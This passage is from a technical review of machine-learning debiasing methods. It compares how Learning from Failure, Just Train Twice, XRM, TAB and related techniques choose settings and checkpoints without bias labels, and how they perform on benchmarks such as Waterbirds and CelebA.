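On Biased CelebA, Learning from Failure is 7 points ahead of ordinary training at the best epoch but 10 points behind at the last. The same reversal occurs on Colored MNIST. Zhao and colleagues' method barely needs a stopping point, but its threshold η still ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across datasets, and they offer only a rule of thumb for choosing it.

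The choice of checkpoint can matter even when the training data have true bias labels. With these labels, De Moura Matos and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 80.4% on CivilComments when they pick the checkpoint on a validation set, and 67.9% when they use the last step. In their CelebA test without bias labels, described earlier, using the last step lowers unbiased accuracy from 87.5% to 85.1%. Picking the three best runs for these averages presumably also required knowing the unbiased accuracy.

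### Why validation accuracy favours biased models

Without bias labels, researchers usually choose the settings that give the highest average accuracy on validation data with the same bias as the training data. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why this fails.

Choosing settings by average validation accuracy can favour a model that relies on the shortcut, because the shortcut also works on the validation set. Suppose 1% of the validation samples are bias-conflicting. A model that gets 99% of the aligned samples and 20% of the conflicting ones right has an average accuracy of 98.2%. A model that gets 90% and 70% right averages only 89.8%, so we would choose the first model.

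The other reason is that early stopping based on average accuracy could end training just as the network is improving on bias-conflicting images. A network has to unlearn part of the shortcut before it can generalise. In a ResNet-34 trained on Waterbirds, accuracy on bias-conflicting validation images kept rising, while accuracy on aligned ones fell for many epochs and then recovered. Average accuracy dipped in between.

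Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use the "price of unawareness" to measure how much choosing settings without bias labels lowers worst-group accuracy. It is the best test worst-group accuracy among all the settings tried, divided by the test worst-group accuracy of the setting with the highest validation accuracy. A price of 1 means there was no loss.

| Method and dataset | Worst-group accuracy of the setting with the highest validation accuracy (%) | Mean over all settings (%) | Price of unawareness |
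|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure, Waterbirds | 51.1 | 51.7 | 1.32 |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | 44.5 | 49.6 | 1.36 |
| Learning from Failure, CelebA | 40.0 | 45.6 | 1.68 |
| Just Train Twice, CelebA | 37.8 | 41.1 | 1.25 |

In all four cases, a setting picked at random would on average have done slightly better than the one with the highest validation accuracy. The test somewhat disadvantages Just Train Twice, because the learning rate and weight decay were fixed at the values that suited ordinary training, whereas Liu and colleagues had used much stronger weight decay on Waterbirds.

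### The Align-Conflict score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, propose a criterion that gives both kinds of sample equal importance. If a_A is validation accuracy on bias-aligned samples and a_C is accuracy on bias-conflicting ones, the Align-Conflict score is their harmonic mean:

AC = 2·a_A·a_C / (a_A + a_C)

The harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low. The two models in the example above have harmonic means of 33% and 79%, so this criterion selects the second.

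Lee and colleagues compared choosing settings by the AC score with choosing them by average accuracy, across nine training methods. On Waterbirds with 1% bias-conflicting samples, using the AC score raised mean accuracy on bias-conflicting test images from 36.1% to 54.8%, and unbiased accuracy from 62.4% to 67.5%. On BFFHQ, it changed unbiased accuracy by less than one point at every level of bias.

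Using the score avoids the need to build a balanced validation set, which would take rare exceptions away from training. It makes better use of bias labels, but as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, it still requires one for every validation sample.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi and Asadollahzadeh, 2024) replaces the labels with inferred ones, which divide the validation data into environments with different correlations. The method then chooses the model with the highest accuracy in its worst environment. The paper reports near-optimal worst-group accuracy, but the criterion can only be as good as the inferred environments.

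### Counting flipped labels

XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the data and flips labels to match the networks' confident mistakes on held-out examples. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the settings that leave the most training labels different from the originals at the last step, so a label that flips back to its original value doesn't count.

Each flip marks a sample that a network confidently misclassified without having trained on it. If the shortcut causes those mistakes, more flips mean that the two networks are more biased and separate the exceptions more cleanly. On Waterbirds, the share of flipped labels correlated strongly with the final classifier's worst-group accuracy.

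However, the count includes no penalty for flipping the wrong labels. A perfect run on Waterbirds would flip only the labels of the 240 bias-conflicting images, or 5% of the total. A run that also flipped the labels of 300 hard aligned images would reach 11%, so its settings would be chosen instead. In an extreme case, two networks that had collapsed into always answering "landbird" could flip the labels of all 1,113 waterbirds (23%). In the published Waterbirds run, almost all the flipped labels belonged to the two bias-conflicting groups, but a user without bias labels could not check this.

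A high flip count also can't show that the easier feature is the wrong one. Pezeshki and colleagues use a second pair of digit datasets whose pooled training data are identical. In both, shape predicts the label 85% of the time and colour 75%. The flip counts should therefore be about the same, but XRM raised test accuracy from 67% to 82% when shape was the reliable feature and lowered it from 75% to 40% when colour was.

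The final classifier also has settings, which XRM chooses using the groups it infers for the validation set. Ordinary training tests this step on its own, because it uses groups only to choose the model.

| Worst-group accuracy of ordinary training (%) | Chosen with class labels only | Chosen with XRM's groups | Chosen with human groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 54.3 | 58.6 | 55.1 |
| MetaShift | 64.2 | 71.7 | 69.8 |
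| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| CivilComments | 67.2 | 64.7 | 74.0 |

The inferred groups work at least as well as human-labelled ones on the two image datasets. On CivilComments they work worse than using no groups, which fits the trouble Bayat and colleagues had with inferred groups there.

### A method with nothing to tune

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid the choice by removing the settings. Their method, Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation (TAB), has four steps:

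1. Train an ordinary network until it fits the training data, and record every sample's loss at every epoch.
2. Within each class, divide the samples into two clusters with similar loss curves, using the k-means algorithm.
3. Repeat random samples from the smaller cluster until it is as large as the other one.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged dataset.

Like epoch-ensemble, TAB uses all of training, so nobody has to choose a checkpoint for scoring. The cluster sizes determine the number of copies. If a class had 3,400 samples in one cluster and 200 in the other, the method would add 3,200 copies from the smaller cluster.

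| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | TAB | GroupDRO with true training groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ρ = 98% | 47.0 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Waterbirds | 44.9 | 55.9 | 68.5 |
| CelebA (15% of the training set) | 34.8 | 40.0 | 85.7 |

All three methods used average validation accuracy for model selection or early stopping, which may partly explain why GroupDRO is so far below its usual 91.4% on Waterbirds. TAB's last step therefore still relies on a criterion that favours biased models.

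TAB beat Just Train Twice on all three datasets and matched or beat Learning from Failure. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this result depends on the rivals having to choose their settings without bias labels. The accuracy losses in the earlier table imply that, with its best settings, Learning from Failure reached about 67% on both datasets, while Just Train Twice reached about 60% on Waterbirds and 47% on CelebA. All of these scores are higher than TAB's. On Colored MNIST, the same calculation puts both rivals at about 62% with their best settings, still slightly below TAB.

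The weak CelebA result probably comes from the clustering. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, the smaller clusters contained about 41% of the exceptions. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that exceptions make up 66% of the enlarged Waterbirds set and 9% of the enlarged CelebA set. The Waterbirds figure can't be right as described, because the smaller clusters make up only half of the enlarged set and the larger ones contain few exceptions. It may be the share in the smaller clusters alone. Either way, most of the samples TAB repeats on CelebA are bias-aligned.

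TAB loses little accuracy when there is no known bias. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, its average accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 74.8% for ordinary training and 69.9% for Just Train Twice. TAB also takes less time than Just Train Twice, whose full search over settings on Colored MNIST took 14.8 times as long as TAB's slowest run.

### Is a small labelled set the answer?

One reply is that a validation set is small enough to label. Pezeshki and colleagues object that anyone with these labels can use them directly to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network. This method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the rest of the network fixed and trains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of samples from each group. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists earlier results for both uses of the labels, choosing settings and retraining the last layer.

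| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Bias labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 |

On these benchmarks, retraining one layer with the same labels beats Just Train Twice by 6 to 7 points and takes much less compute, so the objection is hard to answer.

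A labelled set is less useful for choosing settings when it contains few exceptions to the spurious correlation. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that earlier evaluations often validated on data with plenty of exceptions. They kept the strong correlation in their validation sets and found that choosing settings became unreliable. At ρ = 99%, a random validation set of 1,000 images has about 10 exceptions. If a model's true accuracy on exceptions is 70%, the standard error of the estimate is about 14 percentage points, too large to separate most settings. Retraining the last layer on 10 exceptions would also be difficult.

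Labelling more selectively reduces the number of images that need checking. Finding 100 blond men in CelebA would take about 11,700 checks among random training images, but only about 1,750 among images already labelled "blond". A bias-conflict score could reduce this further. At the 79% precision that Zhao and colleagues reached on Biased CelebA, about 130 flagged images would contain 100 exceptions, though these would be the easiest ones to find.

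Someone still has to know which attribute to label. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that how well Just Train Twice performed depended heavily on which subgroups were used to choose its settings. Labels for the wrong attribute may therefore be of little use.

### How the methods do when others run them

The same 2025 comparison tested Just Train Twice on digits, chest X-rays, CelebA and online comments. With settings chosen by overall validation accuracy, the method beat ordinary training only on the digits. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) used the same criterion on Waterbirds and MetaShift, where Learning from Failure raised worst-group accuracy but Just Train Twice brought no meaningful improvement. Similarly, in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' results, Just Train Twice gained 10 points on Colored MNIST and nothing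 on Waterbirds, while Learning from Failure gained about 5 to 6 points on Waterbirds and CelebA. But on a two-class digit task, Learning from Failure fell to 3%, compared with 56% for ordinary training.

Using bias labels for validation doesn't guarantee success either. Lee and colleagues chose all settings by the AC score and added mildly biased datasets, in which 20% of the samples are bias-conflicting.

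| Unbiased accuracy (%) | Share of conflicting samples | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 49.9 | 76.2 | 77.9 |
| | 20% | 92.8 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| BFFHQ | 1% | 78.1 | 73.4 | 79.0 |
| | 20% | 95.5 | 83.6 | 89.6 |
| Waterbirds | 1% | 64.3 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| | 20% | 79.2 | 72.9 | 78.0 |

When the bias is mild, ordinary training performs best on all three datasets. Three of the four researchers had helped to develop BiasEnsemble, which makes this unfavourable result more credible. On Waterbirds with 1% conflicting samples, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 37.9% to 62.2%, but its overall figure implies that accuracy on aligned images fell from about 91% to 61%.

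The speech emotion benchmark by Lin and colleagues used settings from earlier papers for three methods with an auxiliary biased model: Learning from Failure, the variant that weights the loss by a power of the score, and one that also swaps features between samples. Across two datasets and two sets of speech features, the methods' effects ranged from reducing the gap between men and women in correctly detected emotions by 0.05 to increasing it by 0.02. Reweighting with true gender labels reduced the gap by 0.11 in all four combinations.

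Lin and colleagues' preferred method without gender labels pulls together the internal representations of samples with the same emotion, and uses no auxiliary model. Among the methods that don't use gender labels, it had the smallest gap on acted speech with both sets of features, but with one set it widened the gap on podcasts from 0.18 to 0.25.

Results can also depend on the network. *UNMASK* (2026) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on new tasks without further training. On one of these tasks, Just Train Twice raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 9.0 points but lowered that of BERT, a closely related model, by 12.6 points. The BERT result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points.
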